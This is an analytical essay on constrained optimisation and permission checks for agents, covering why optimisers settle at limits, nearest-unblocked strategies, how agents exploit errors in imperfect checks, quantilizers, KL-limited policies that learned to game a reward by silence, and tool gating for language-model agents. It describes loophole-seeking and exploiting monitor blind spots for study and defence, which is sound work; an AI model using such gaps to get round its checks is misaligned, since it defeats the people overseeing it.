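The hotel agent makes 100 bookings a month and may book the forbidden room B five times. A plan that books B three times and C 97 times has a value of 706. Booking B every time has a value of 900 but uses 100 B bookings. If the agent books B every time with probability 2/97, or about 2%, and otherwise follows the first plan, the expected number of B bookings rises to exactly 5 and the expected value to 710, the most the agent can get within its limit.

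### When the best choice stays inside the limit

The theorem needs an *active constraint*, one that excludes something the optimiser would otherwise choose. Pandit, Ganguly and Ghosh (2026), in *Cancellation-Free Constrained SquareCB for Safe Controller Selection*, worked out when a limit stops being active for a simulated drone. Their program picks one of six controllers for each flight, and the limit applies to the drone's average overshoot above its target height. The best choice without a limit overshoots by about 2.0 cm, so a limit of 3 cm would change nothing.

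The theorem also requires that the agent can randomise. Suppose an agent must choose one of three plans, with costs of 0, 3 and 8 and rewards of 0, 5 and 9, and its budget is 5. Without randomising, it picks the second plan and leaves 2 units unspent. If it can randomise, it picks the second plan 60% of the time and the third 40% of the time, which on average uses the whole budget and gives a reward of 6.6. A neural network may also be unable to represent the best policy, in which case the theorem doesn't establish where the best available one lies.

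When a limit applies to each action rather than to an average over actions, whether the best permitted action lies at the limit depends on how the score changes as actions approach it. A driver in a hurry drives at the speed limit, while a driver who wants to save fuel may go slower. *Stochastic Ranking for Constrained Evolutionary Optimization* (Runarsson and Yao, 2000) used 13 test problems and described the optimum as lying inside the permitted region in only two of them. But researchers choose such problems because they are hard, so the share with the optimum at a limit may be lower in ordinary use.

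Sometimes a solution lies inside the limits only because the search stopped too early. *An Efficient Constraint Handling Method for Genetic Algorithms* (Deb, 1998) includes a test problem with five variables and 38 constraints. The best previously published solution touched none of the limits, but Deb found one that was 0.5% better and lay on five of them.

### How closely trained agents track a budget

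Learning algorithms often end up over or under the budget. In *Adversarial Constrained Policy Optimization*, Ma, Ji and Gao (2024) trained simulated robots with five algorithms, including their own, ACPO, and a cost budget of 25. The table shows average costs after training, over five runs each.

| Task | ACPO | PPO with a Lagrange multiplier | IPO | CPO | CRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car, Goal | 26.9 | 21.0 | 27.5 | 27.7 | 30.4 |
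| Car, Circle | 24.3 | 151.6 | 26.8 | 35.1 | 33.2 |
| Point, Goal | 26.7 | 33.5 | 27.9 | 26.4 | 29.9 |
| Point, Circle | 1.1 | 92.0 | 6.2 | 12.9 | 109.1 |

Half of the 20 averages are within 5 units of the budget, and 15 are above it. In the last row, CPO used about half its budget and earned a reward of 32.7. CRPO earned almost exactly the same reward at more than eight times the cost. An agent's distance from its budget is therefore a poor measure of how well it does the task.

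Fan and colleagues ran a similar navigation task and found that CRPO and another existing method, ESPO, settled well inside the cost limit. Their own algorithm stayed closer to the limit and got more reward. Each of its updates has one part that raises reward while keeping cost roughly constant, and another that moves cost towards the limit from either side, which raises the cost of an agent below it. If the constraint isn't active, that extra cost would gain nothing, so a designer should first check that it raises reward. Fan and colleagues show that a small increase in cost is sure to help only when the changes that raise cost also tend to raise reward.

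The method from Pandit and colleagues targets the cost limit more directly. In each round, it finds the smallest penalty weight that keeps the estimated cost within the limit, and it mixes two policies if no single weight brings the cost exactly to the limit. They tested it on a building's thermostat with three limits on discomfort. After 20,000 simulated days, average discomfort was within 2% of the limit in all three cases.

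### How often single episodes go over

An agent that tracks an average budget closely will exceed it in many individual episodes. In *Utility-Constrained Policy Optimization*, Moghimi and Ávila Pires (2026) measured how many, using a simulated car that had to reach a series of goals while avoiding hazards, with a cost budget of 25. Some agents had a limit on average cost, and others had a limit on average *excess*, the amount by which an episode's cost goes over 25, or zero if it doesn't. Under the second limit, episodes below 25 can't offset those above it, because the excess is never negative.

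They trained some policies for this budget alone and others to handle any budget up to 30. The results cover five training runs with 1,000 test episodes each.

| Trained for | Limit on | Return | Average cost | Episodes over 25 | Average cost of those episodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Many budgets | average cost | 34.0 | 24.4 | 36.4% | 46.0 |
| Many budgets | average excess | 33.3 | 11.0 | 9.4% | 31.4 |
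| This budget | average cost | 36.8 | 21.1 | 32.6% | 53.6 |
| This budget | average excess | 30.1 | 2.9 | 0.7% | 33.3 |

The first agent kept its average cost just under the budget, as expected from the theorem, but it went over in more than a third of episodes, and those episodes cost nearly twice the budget. Costs vary between episodes, so an agent that must keep almost every episode under 25 needs a much lower average.

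The stricter limit lowers the return by 2% in the first two rows and by 18% in the last two. The more flexible agent's return was 33.3, about 10% less than the 36.8 of the best agent with a limit on average cost.

The budget mattered much less in most of the tasks where a robot had to run without breaking a speed limit. In two of these tasks, the new method got more reward than the other methods while hardly ever breaking the limit.

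### Quantities that nobody limited

The theorem concerns a quantity that the designer has limited. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of advanced AI, has argued that strong optimisers also push other quantities to extremes. Arbital's *Edge instantiation* illustrates this with Bill Hibbard's proposal to give AI systems the goal of making people smile. Yudkowsky replied that an AI could get the highest score by filling space with microscopic smiling faces. The goal rewards more faces without limiting their size, so the best solution makes them as small as possible.

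The article attributes a general form of this point to Stuart Russell, who observed that maximising some features of a solution tends to push the unconstrained ones to extreme values. This happens when the features compete. For example, maximising the number of faces favours smaller faces because they leave room for more, but it doesn't favour an extreme colour if colour has no effect on the number.

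Capping the score doesn't necessarily help. Suppose an agent scores 1 if a cauldron contains at least four buckets of water and 0 otherwise. It might still flood the room, because adding more water raises the probability of success from 99.9% to 99.99%. Subtracting 0.001 from the score for the extra work would stop it, since the gain is only 0.0009, but the designer has to think of that penalty beforehand. An agent that accepts any plan with at least a 99.9% chance of success could also flood the room if some other part of its reasoning, such as a step that saves memory, favoured that plan.

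Yudkowsky's *nearest unblocked strategy* argument is that when the designer forbids the extreme solution, the agent picks the best remaining one, which may be nearly the same. For example, if a rule bars the agent from moving more than 50 kg of material, it can build helpers to carry water for it. *Nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches* explains that the agent tried the forbidden behaviour because it scored well, so similar behaviours probably score well too. A comment on that post mentions a real case in which Douglas Lenat's program Eurisko several times found a nearby strategy for a naval wargame after the rules changed.

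### Testing the argument on a price cap

Suppose the hotel agent ranks rooms by comfort alone, and the company wants to spend no more than $200 a night.

| Room | Comfort | Advertised rate | Total with fees |
|---|---|---|---|
| F | 7 | $150 | $150 |
| G | 8 | $200 | $200 |
| H | 9 | $199 | $239 |
| I | 10 | $260 | $260 |

Without a rule, the agent books option I. If the company caps the advertised rate at $200, the agent books option H, which costs $239 in total. The check works correctly, but the rule limits the wrong price. If the company caps the total at $200 instead, the agent books option G, which is still at the limit. This does no harm if the company is content to pay $200.

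The company could also change the objective. If the agent subtracts 1 point for every $25 of the total, F scores 1, G scores 0, and H and I score less than zero. The agent books F, and neither cap affects its choice.

Yudkowsky's arguments therefore apply only when the objective still favours what the rule was meant to stop and the rule still permits some of it. Fixing either the objective or the rule is enough here, but that is much harder when an agent can search far more options than its designer can inspect. Arbital lists three broad approaches: an objective that covers everything people care about, an optimiser that doesn't push any part of its search to extremes, and an agent that avoids large side effects. It describes the last two as open problems. It calls the claim that simple fixes keep failing a hypothesis, and supports it mainly with thought experiments.

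A list of permitted options leaves fewer loopholes than a list of forbidden ones, because it excludes new tricks. The disadvantage is that it also excludes useful new options.

Another reply is to let the agent work out the purpose of the rules. In *Nearest unblocked strategy versus learning patches*, a cleaning robot breaks a white vase, then a blue one after its designer forbids breaking white vases, and so on. The post suggests that the robot should infer from these corrections that it shouldn't break any vase. One commenter points out that this works best when the intended rule is simpler than the loophole. If people reward an AI by pressing a button, "get people to press the button" may be a simpler explanation of its rewards than the goal they had in mind. The author later wrote that they no longer really agreed with the post.

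### Searching through forbidden candidates

An optimiser can end on a permitted option without considering only permitted options along the way. *Evolutionary algorithms*, for example, keep a population of candidate solutions, make altered copies of the better ones, and repeat. Deb proposed three rules for comparing two candidates:

1. A permitted candidate beats a forbidden one.
2. Of two permitted candidates, the one with the better objective value wins.
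3. Of two forbidden candidates, the one with the smaller violation wins.

These rules never add a violation to an objective value, so they need no penalty weight. They put avoiding violations strictly ahead of improving the objective, so forbidden candidates rarely survive once the population contains enough permitted ones.

In one of Deb's tests, only 0.7% of the search space was permitted, and the optimum lay on the edge of the permitted region. All 50 runs of Deb's method found a permitted solution, and 58% came within 1% of the optimum. A rival method with a fixed penalty weight of 1 found no permitted solution in 11 of its 50 runs. When the task was to design a welded beam, 13 of 50 runs with that weight found no permitted design. With larger weights, every run found one, but in most runs the best design was more than 50% worse than the optimum, because the first permitted candidate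 soon took over the population.

Runarsson and Yao considered a similar problem: when the permitted options form separate regions, a search that always rejects forbidden candidates can get stuck in a poor one. Their *stochastic ranking* sorts the population by comparing neighbours. If both are permitted, the one with the better objective value wins. Otherwise, the method compares objective values with probability *p* and violations the rest of the time. With *p* = 0.45, a forbidden candidate with a better objective value beats a permitted one in 45% of direct comparisons, so the search can pass through forbidden regions. Only permitted solutions count in the final results.

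With *p* = 0, which is similar to Deb's rules, the search did worse than with *p* = 0.45 on 6 of the 13 problems and about equally well on the other 7. Raising *p* from 0.45 to 0.475 generally improved the results, but on one problem only 6 of 30 runs found a permitted solution. When *p* was above 0.5, permitted solutions were hard to find on nearly every problem.

Later methods kept the idea but applied it differently. Wang and colleagues (2007), in *An Adaptive Tradeoff Model for Constrained Evolutionary Optimization*, used different rules at different stages of the search and matched or beat stochastic ranking on 13 test functions. For the first 80% of the search, *RDEx-CSOP* (2026) treats small violations as permitted, within a tolerance that depends on the current candidates and tightens over time. After that, it allows none. *A quantitative pairwise comparison-based constraint handling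 technique for constrained optimization* (2023) notes that this kind of comparison, with zero tolerance, is the same as putting permission first.

Near misses can be especially useful when small changes have large effects. *REFINE* (2026) evolves written strategies for sorting security alerts, and a strategy must catch every real threat. One that catches 87.5% may be one rule away from catching them all, so discarding it wastes a good starting point. *REFINE* attributes this waste to rankings that put violations first, but Deb's third rule would rank this strategy above one that catches 75%. The criticism applies fully only if the ranking treats all failures alike, or if permitted candidates crowd out the near miss.

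Temporarily loosening limits can also help learning agents. Ma and colleagues trained a simulated four-legged robot with limits that started loose and adapted as it learned. It earned a reward of 0.93, compared with 0.85 for the same underlying method with fixed limits. Both versions met the required limits at the end. However, the robot has to perform forbidden actions to learn from them. Breaking the limits is harmless in a simulator or on a list of beam designs, but a real robot could do damage.

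### Which designs change the pull

Under the conditions set out earlier, an agent reaches the same best permitted choice whether it removes forbidden options before ranking or checks for them afterwards, so the order doesn't change its tendency to act at the limit. Action projection strengthens that tendency before the agent has learned anything, because it moves blocked proposals to the limit.

The design of a penalty can change where the agent stops. Suppose that an agent can earn at most 10√*x* by incurring an expected cost of *x*, and that its budget is 5. With a fixed penalty of *w* per unit of cost, the best choice is *x* = 25/*w*². If *w* is 2, the agent chooses 6.25, which is over the budget, and if *w* is 2.5, it chooses 4. The agent stops where further cost would add more penalty than earnings, regardless of the budget. A Lagrange multiplier moves *w* towards 2.24, the value at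 which the agent stops at exactly 5, so the agent's best choice moves back towards the budget.

IPO, one of the algorithms in the table above, uses a *barrier* that makes the score fall ever more steeply as the cost approaches the budget. It adds

$$\frac{\log(B - x)}{t}$$

to the score, where *t* sets how sharp the barrier is. If each unit of cost earns 1 unit of reward, the best choice is 1/*t* below the budget. With *t* = 10 and *B* = 5, the agent stops at 4.9. But this holds only if the agent knows its own cost. In the experiments by Ma and colleagues, IPO's average cost exceeded the budget in three of the four tasks.

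Giving safety strict priority stops agents from favouring actions at the limit of what is permitted, but makes them favour the opposite extreme, as with the car that stays at home. Adding a threshold makes them favour actions at the limit again.

### What a safety margin costs

A designer who wants the agent to stay clear of the limit can enforce a stricter one. If the constraint isn't active, a small margin doesn't reduce the reward. If it is, the optimal Lagrange multiplier approximates the reward lost per unit of margin. In the example with 10√*x*, the multiplier at a budget of 5 is 2.24. Lowering the budget to 4 reduces the reward from 22.4 to 20, a loss of 2.4.

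When the agent can randomise, each further unit of margin reduces what it can earn by at least as much as the unit before. This follows from the same mixing argument. If an agent can earn one amount with a budget of 5 and another with a budget of 3, it can toss a fair coin to choose between the two policies and earn at least the average of the two amounts with a budget of 4.

Pandit and colleagues measured this for their drone. The loss is the lowest tracking error achievable within each limit, and the multiplier is in the program's internal units.

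| Limit on average overshoot | Loss | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0 cm | 0.116 | 0.11 |
| 1.75 cm | 0.125 | 1.16 |
| 0.5 cm | 0.292 | 6.04 |

Tightening the limit from 2.0 to 1.75 cm raised the loss by about 7%. Tightening it further to 0.5 cm more than doubled the loss, which rose about four times as much per centimetre as in the first step.

When an agent has several limits, the return it loses to a stricter limit depends on which one the designer tightens. Moghimi and Ávila Pires trained a car with separate budgets for entering hazards, touching vases and moving vases. With all three budgets at zero, the car earned a return of −0.3. Raising only the hazard budget to 25 increased the return to 2.4, and raising only the budget for touching vases increased it to 2.2. Raising only the budget for moving vases increased it to 6.6, so the strict limit on moving vases reduced the return the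 most.

If the check is exact and the agent controls its actions precisely, keeping a margin from the limit gives up reward without preventing any violations. The margin can be worth the lost reward when the check makes mistakes, since an agent at the limit has no room for error.

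## What happens when the permission check makes mistakes

The order of the checks matters most when the permission check makes mistakes, because an agent's preferences can lead it to the few forbidden options that the check missed. How often this happens depends more on how many tempting forbidden options are checked than on the check's error rate.

### A check that misses 1 in 100

Suppose an agent has 1,000 permitted options with values spread evenly from 0 to 1, and 1,000 forbidden ones with values spread evenly from 0.5 to 1.5. The check passes every permitted option and wrongly passes each forbidden option with probability 1%, independently of the others. On average, 1,010 options pass, and 10 of them, about 1%, are forbidden.

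A filter-then-rank agent picks the best option that passes. Half of the forbidden options are worth more than any permitted one, so the agent breaks the rule if the check misses even one of those 500. The probability of that is

$$1 - 0.99^{500} \approx 99.3\%$$

A rank-then-filter agent that proposes only its favourite breaks the rule 1% of the time. If the agent may try again after a refusal, the probability that it has broken the rule after *k* proposals is 1 − 0.99ᵏ.

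| Design | Forbidden action | Permitted action | No action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter-then-rank | 99.3% | 0.7% | 0% |
| Rank-then-filter, 1 proposal | 1.0% | 0% | 99.0% |
| Rank-then-filter, 10 proposals | 9.6% | 0% | 90.4% |
| Rank-then-filter, 100 proposals | 63.4% | 0% | 36.6% |

The agent with one proposal is safe only because it almost never acts. Its 500 favourite options are all forbidden, so whenever it acts, it breaks the rule. It differs from the filter-then-rank agent because of the limit on retries. If it kept proposing until something passed, it would choose exactly what the filter-then-rank agent chooses. The earlier result about order therefore still holds for a check that gives each option a fixed verdict, even a wrong one.

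*Selected-Risk Calibration for Feasibility at Returned Decisions* (Thind, Liang and colleagues, 2026) defines *selected risk* as the probability that the final choice is forbidden. Here the check's error rate is 1%, but the selected risk of filtering first is 99.3%. To lower the selected risk to 1%, the check could miss only about 1 in 50,000 forbidden options.

The gap is this large because the forbidden options are so attractive. If forbidden and permitted options had values drawn from the same range, each of the 1,010 passing options would be equally likely to rank first, and the selected risk would be about 1%.

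Wrongly blocking permitted options does much less harm to an agent that filters first than wrongly allowing forbidden ones. If the check blocked 10% of the permitted options, the best remaining option would be worth only about 0.0001 less on average. An agent that proposes only its favourite option would do nothing in 10% of the cases where that option was permitted.

### When the errors are correlated

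The figures change if the check tends to make the same mistake about several options. Suppose the forbidden options come in groups of ten near-copies, and the check either catches a whole group or misses it. There are now 50 tempting groups instead of 500 tempting options, and the selected risk of filtering first falls to 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or 39%. An agent with ten proposals uses them all on one group, so its selected risk is 1%. In the extreme case, where the check fails completely 1% of the time and works perfectly otherwise, every design has a selected risk of 1%.

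The check's mistakes can be far worse when they correlate with an option's value. If the check misses exactly the ten most valuable forbidden options, even the agent with one proposal breaks the rule every time. This could happen if the trick that makes an option valuable also hides it from the check. But if the check misses only forbidden options worth less than 1, an agent that picks the best passing option never picks one of them.

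A second check helps a lot if its mistakes are independent of the first one's. Two such checks, each with a 1% error rate, both miss a forbidden option 1 time in 10,000, and the selected risk of filtering first drops to about 5%. But if the second check also misses a third of the forbidden options that the first one misses, the selected risk is still 81%.

Language models that judge answers often make the same mistakes. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, found that a third of wrong answers to problems from MATH-500, a mathematics benchmark, were each accepted by at least six of eight judges. Iyengar also worked out that, given enough attempts, a majority vote of repeated judgments lowers the share of accepted answers that are correct if it raises the acceptance rate of wrong answers by a larger factor than that of right answers. For example, a vote meets this condition if it raises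 the rate for wrong answers from 30% to 36% (a factor of 1.2) and the rate for right answers from 90% to 97% (a factor of about 1.08). Real judges met the condition on MATH-500 but not on GPQA, a set of science questions.

### Retrying without a ranking

In the example, retries are dangerous because the agent starts with its favourites. Language models often retry differently, by generating answers at random until one passes. If each answer is good with probability *p*, and the check passes all good answers and a share *f* of bad ones, the probability that a passing answer is bad is

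$$\frac{f(1-p)}{p + f(1-p)}$$

When the agent draws at random from the 2,000 options, *p* = 0.5, and with *f* = 0.01 an option that passes the check has a 1% chance of being bad. On a hard problem where only 1% of answers are good (*p* = 0.01), that chance rises to 50%. More attempts make it more likely that the agent finds an answer that passes, but they don't make that answer more likely to be good.

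An answer that passes only after many failures therefore deserves suspicion. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) reports that when human experts re-examined passing answers, they found more false passes among those that had taken more attempts, while language-model judges underestimated the problem. *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling* (2025) mathematically analyzes a similar design, which picks the highest-scoring of several candidates, and finds that the probability of accepting a bad answer to a hard prompt rises with the number of candidates.

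These checks test whether an answer is correct rather than whether an action is allowed, but the arithmetic is the same.

### The optimizer's curse

Economists know a related effect from estimates of value. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) shows that someone who always picks the option with the highest estimate should expect disappointment, even if no estimate is biased. If the options are equally good and their estimates have independent, normally distributed errors, the highest estimate is too high on average by 0.85 standard deviations with three options and 1.54 with ten.

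Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, gives a short proof. Let *V* be an estimate and μ the true value, let *i\** be the option with the highest estimate, and let *j* be the option that is truly best. Then

$$V_{i^*} - \mu_{i^*} \;\ge\; V_{i^*} - \mu_j \;\ge\; V_j - \mu_j$$

The first step holds because *j* has the highest true value, and the second because *i\** has the highest estimate. The right-hand side averages zero, so the disappointment on the left-hand side averages zero or more.

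With constraints, the option an agent chooses tends to turn out less safe or more expensive than it estimated, rather than less valuable. Suppose a company caps the price of a room at $200, and ten especially comfortable rooms really cost $215 each. The hotel agent estimates each price with a typical error of $10, so each of these rooms has a 6.7% chance of passing the check. There is about a 50% chance that at least one of the ten passes. When one does, the agent prefers it to the rooms that really cost less than $200 because it is more comfortable, and so books a room whose price it has underestimated.

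Errors that all the estimates share reduce the effect. If the agent gets the tax rate wrong, it misjudges all ten prices together, so having more rooms doesn't give it more chances to be wrong.

Smith and Winkler propose treating each estimate with some scepticism and combining it with what is already known about similar options. If rooms of this kind cost $215 on average and typically vary by $10, an estimate of $198 with an error of $10 should become $206.50, and the room fails the check. But the agent needs to know what such rooms usually cost, and Ben-Haim asks where the probabilities for this adjustment would come from.

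### Why a margin that works at random points can fail

Another remedy is to add a safety margin. When engineers can't write down a constraint exactly, they often train a model to predict it. A standard method, *split conformal prediction*, then measures the model's errors at random points and chooses a margin large enough for, say, 90% of them. The margin *covers* a point if the true value is no worse than the prediction plus the margin.

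Thind and colleagues proved that such coverage puts no limit on the selected risk. In their example, an option is a point (*u*, *v*) in a square with sides of length 1, and the two constraints are

$$\text{true rule:}\;\; u + v \le 1 \qquad\qquad \text{learned rule:}\;\; v \le 1$$

The learned rule ignores *u*, so its error at each point is *u*. A margin of 0.9 covers 90% of random points and changes the learned rule to *v* ≤ 0.1.

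Every agent in the example wants *v* to be as large as possible, so it chooses *v* = 0.1. Some agents also want a small *u* and choose (0, 0.1), which is allowed. The rest want a large *u* and choose (1, 0.1), which breaks the true rule because *u* + *v* = 1.1. The selected risk is the share of agents that want a large *u*, and it can be anything from 0% to 100%.

Raising the coverage to 99% changes the second choice to (1, 0.01), which is still forbidden. The violation shrinks from 0.1 to 0.01, so a larger margin helps if small violations do little harm. A learned rule that errs equally in both directions leads to the same result.

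When a learned constraint is active, the agent's choice lies exactly on the constraint's boundary. Under mild conditions, a random test point has zero probability of landing there. Statisticians can sometimes correct for a mismatch between test points and the points that matter by giving some test points more weight, but that doesn't work here because there are no test points on the boundary to reweight.

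Thind and colleagues tested the margin on three simulated design problems. A methane reactor had to produce enough benzene, the Williams–Otto chemical plant had to make enough of its product, and Hanoi's water network needed enough pressure at every junction. The table shows how often the chosen design broke the true constraint, averaged over five runs with 200 objectives each.

| Problem | No margin | With the margin |
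|---|---|---|
| Methane reactor | 48.8% | 48.5% |
| Williams–Otto plant | 36.6% | 35.2% |
| Hanoi water network | 50.7% | 48.5% |

The margin covered 89% to 94% of random points in these runs but hardly changed the number of violations. In a separate experiment with 30 runs, it covered about 90% or more of random points in every run, but less than 90% of the chosen designs in 26 runs. In the worst run, it covered 17% of the chosen designs.

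Most of the loss of coverage came from the optimiser's choice of points, rather than from a margin that was too small everywhere near the boundary. The researchers also measured coverage at random points that were as close to the boundary as the chosen designs. In almost every run where they could make the comparison, the margin covered the random points better, by 12 to 70 percentage points.

A stricter margin, meant to cover 99% of random points, protected the chosen designs when the learned model was a formula, but it made their objective values about 20% to 26% worse. When the model was a neural network, coverage of the chosen designs still fell short.

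### Calibrating on the chosen actions

Thind and colleagues' own method, *selected-risk calibration*, tests a margin on the designs that the optimiser actually chooses:

1. Draw a set of objectives and let the optimiser choose a design for each one, using several candidate margins that give up the same amount of performance.
2. Test the chosen designs against the true constraint, and keep the candidate margin with the fewest violations.
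3. Draw 300 new objectives, let the optimiser choose again with that margin, and count the violations.
4. Certify the margin if the count is low enough.

Step 3 must use new objectives because picking the margin with the fewest violations in step 2 is itself subject to the optimizer's curse. For a target risk of 12%, the researchers certified a margin if at most 19 of the 300 designs (6.3%) broke the constraint. The limit is this strict because they certified up to 40 margins and wanted 95% confidence that none of them exceeded the target.

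They then tested 30 of the margins on 200 further objectives each. The 22 certified margins had violation rates of at most 5%, and the 8 rejected ones had rates between 13% and 20%, so certification classified all 30 correctly as safe or unsafe.

In another experiment, they used the errors at chosen designs to learn a more flexible correction, and compared it with existing methods at equal cost in performance. It had fewer violations or the same number in 57 of 62 comparisons. These are the violation rates at the highest of three cost levels:

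| Method | Methane | Williams–Otto | Hanoi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correction learned from chosen designs | 7% | 8% | 10% |
| C-MICL (margin scaled to predicted error) | 33% | 34% | 44% |
| W-MICL (C-MICL with several models) | 27% | 20% | 7% |
| Larger constant margin | 26% | 20% | 22% |

A method can have fewer violations than the alternatives and still be unsafe. At the lowest cost level, the learned correction broke the constraint 42% of the time on the methane reactor. The full method would have withheld certification in this case, which the other methods cannot do.

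The main drawback is that someone has to test many chosen actions against the true constraint. One margin took 1,800 such tests, 1,500 to select it and 300 to certify it. That is reasonable with a simulator but not if each test could cause real harm. The certificate also covers only the optimiser and the mix of objectives used in the tests. A better optimiser may find mistakes that the tested one missed, so a designer who upgrades the agent must recertify the margin.

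### Chance constraints and fresh tests

A *chance constraint* deals with uncertainty about the world by requiring that an action *x* meet its limits with at least a set probability:

$$\Pr_{\xi}\left[x \text{ meets its limits under conditions } \xi\right] \ge \alpha$$

For example, a production plan might have to meet demand in 90% of possible scenarios. This requirement controls how often the plan falls short, which a budget for average cost doesn't.

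A chance constraint doesn't remove the selection problem, because the agent still has to estimate the probability. A common method draws a sample of scenarios and finds the best plan that works in 90% of them. The optimiser can then pick a plan that suits this sample but does worse on others. Dumouchelle, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Optimization for One, Feasibility for Most*, found that such plans often fell short of the required probability on new scenarios. Methods with a built-in guarantee met it, but their objective values were several percent worse.

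Dumouchelle and colleagues instead generate many candidate plans and test them on scenarios that played no part in generating them. Picking the best candidate that passes is another selection, so a version with a guarantee raises the pass mark. By a standard result, Hoeffding's inequality, testing *N* candidates on *T* fresh scenarios requires raising it by at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{\ln(N/\delta)}{2T}}$$

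where δ is the permitted probability that any unsafe candidate passes. With 10,000 scenarios and δ = 5%, the pass mark rises by 1.2 percentage points for one candidate, 2.2 for a thousand and 2.9 for a million. Kim and Jang (2026), in *Chance-constrained selection of sequential intervention strategies from counterfactual estimates*, prove a similar guarantee for sequences of actions with a cost budget, which also loosens only with the logarithm of the number of candidates.

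This looks much better than the 2,000-option example, where 500 tempting options were enough to defeat a check with a 1% error rate. The results differ because more fresh scenarios make each test more accurate, whereas a check with a fixed blind spot makes the same mistake every time. Fresh scenarios also can't reveal a mistake in the model that generates them.

In tests on three kinds of problem, the version with the guarantee met the required probability every time. Its average objective value was at most 0.64% worse than the best value any method found.

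### Choosing at random among the good options

An agent can also limit the damage from a bad check by optimising less. Jessica Taylor, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), proposed the *quantilizer*, which MIRI's *New paper* (2015) presents as an alternative to agents that maximise expected utility. A quantilizer starts from a base distribution, such as the actions people usually take. It ranks these actions by value and picks at random from the top share *q*, which is the best tenth when *q* = 10%.

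As Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, restates Taylor's result, the probability of any action *a* satisfies

$$Q(a) \le \frac{D(a)}{q}$$

where *D*(*a*) is its probability under the base distribution. The selected risk is therefore at most 1/*q* times the risk of an action drawn from the base distribution.

In the 2,000-option example, the base distribution can be a random draw from the options that pass the check. If ten forbidden options pass, with values spread evenly over their range, the results are:

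| Share *q* | Selected risk | Upper bound | Average value of permitted choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.0% | 1.0% | 0.50 |
| 50% | 2.0% | 2.0% | 0.75 |
| 10% | 5.9% | 9.9% | 0.95 |
| 1% | 50% | 99% | 1.00 |

Drawing from the top tenth gives up little value and cuts the selected risk from over 99% to about 6%. The quantilizer also always acts, unlike the agent with one proposal. The bound holds no matter which options the check gets wrong. If the check misses the ten most valuable forbidden options, the top tenth contains all ten and the selected risk is 9.9%, while an agent that picks the best passing option breaks the rule every time.

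The bound limits harm only to the extent that the base distribution is safe, and it weakens quickly if harm depends on a combination of actions. An agent that makes ten decisions with *q* = 10% can be up to 10¹⁰ times as likely as the base distribution to produce a particular harmful sequence.

Carey tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks with flawed rewards. In one, the agent had to make a one-legged robot hop forwards but was rewarded for leaning forwards. Quantilizers did better than full optimisers on the true objective in all three tasks. They clearly beat plain imitation of human players only in the hopping task, with *q* = 1%, and did somewhat worse than imitation in the other two. So a designer who has good demonstrations may gain little from optimising.

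### Staying close to a trusted policy

A related safeguard, common in the training of language models, limits how far an agent's policy may move from a base policy. The usual measure is Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, in units called *nats*. Making an event certain when its base probability is *p* requires a divergence of ln(1/*p*) nats, or about 10 nats for a 1-in-22,000 event. Giving any probability to an action that has zero probability under the base policy makes the divergence infinite, so the limit rules that action out.

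A budget that sounds small can allow a great deal of optimisation. In the 2,000-option example, always choosing the best of 1,010 equally likely options uses only ln 1,010 ≈ 6.9 nats, so a budget of 10 nats wouldn't restrict the agent.

*RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) identifies a further problem when the base policy is a model that learned to imitate trusted people. A careful imitator can't be certain what those people would do in a new situation, so it gives some probability to actions they would never take. The agent can exploit that probability. Even if the agent stays close to the imitator, and the imitator is a good model of the people, the agent may be infinitely far from the people by the same measure.

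The paper's main theorem covers an idealised imitator that gives some weight to every computable pattern of behaviour and more to simple ones. After any unprecedented event, some policy earns nearly the highest possible reward with only limited KL divergence from the imitator. That divergence depends on how simple the event and the reward are, and more training data barely increases it, because simple new events keep occurring.

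In another of their experiments, an agent played a teacher in written conversations. Its reward was another model's rating of how positive the student's replies were. The language model Mixtral played the student and served as the base policy. With a budget of 20 nats per conversation, the agent learned to say nothing, which led the student to say nothing back and earned a neutral score each time. With 10 nats, it did this less consistently. The agent used most of its budget at the start, because continuing the silence took few nats once the conversation had fallen into that pattern. A fixed budget therefore didn't make the behaviour rarer in longer conversations.

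GPT-3.5 preferred the original model's teaching to the 20-nat agent's in 89% of comparisons and to the 10-nat agent's in 85%. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even 1 in 22,000 real conversations would contain such a silent teacher. If they are right, the 10-nat agent stayed within its limit relative to the imitator but exceeded it relative to the people the imitator copied. The experiment doesn't test the whole theorem, because silence is simple for reasons unrelated to how much reward it earns.

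They propose a more cautious imitator, which keeps every model of the trusted person that is still plausible and gives each action the lowest probability that any of those models gives it. If three plausible models put the probability of an action at 20%, 10% and zero, the imitator uses zero, and an agent with a KL limit can't take that action. Where the models disagree, the probabilities add up to less than 1, and the agent asks a person for help with the remaining probability. If the true model is among those the imitator keeps, an agent that stays close to the imitator is guaranteed to stay at least as close to the trusted person. Nobody has yet found a practical way to compute such an imitator, so Cohen and colleagues could not test it.

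## Where language-model agents check permission, and with what results

The program that carries out a language model's tool calls gives developers several ways to check permission, and training adds one more:

- The program can hide forbidden tools before the model chooses.
- The program can give the model advice while it chooses, such as a written rule or a warning, and leave the decision to the model.
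- A gate can inspect each call that the model proposes and block it.
- The developer can train the model in advance to follow the rule without a reminder.

Hiding tools is a form of filter-then-rank, and a gate is a form of rank-then-filter. Advice and training change the model's ranking, much as a penalty does, so the model can still choose a forbidden action.

### Hiding tools

In Salesforce's *Agent Script Pattern*, a guide for people who build customer-service agents, developers attach an "available when" condition to a tool, and the model can't use the tool until the condition holds. For example, the tool that creates a return appears only if the customer's order is eligible for one. Salesforce's reasons for hiding tools are that customers might otherwise persuade the model to use a feature that the rules don't allow, and that the model might make reasoning errors in a long conversation.

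A list of tools can only include a tool or leave it out, but permission often depends on how the agent uses the tool. Suppose the hotel agent has a single booking tool and specifies which room to book. Hiding the tool prevents the agent from booking C, but showing it lets the agent book B, which company rules forbid. If φ(*u*, *x*) is the permission check for tool *u* with arguments *x*, hiding tools gives the right result only when φ(*u*, *x*) is the same for every *x*. The developer could offer a narrower tool that accepts only C and D, but somebody would have to list the permitted arguments in advance, which is impractical for a shell command or the text of an email.

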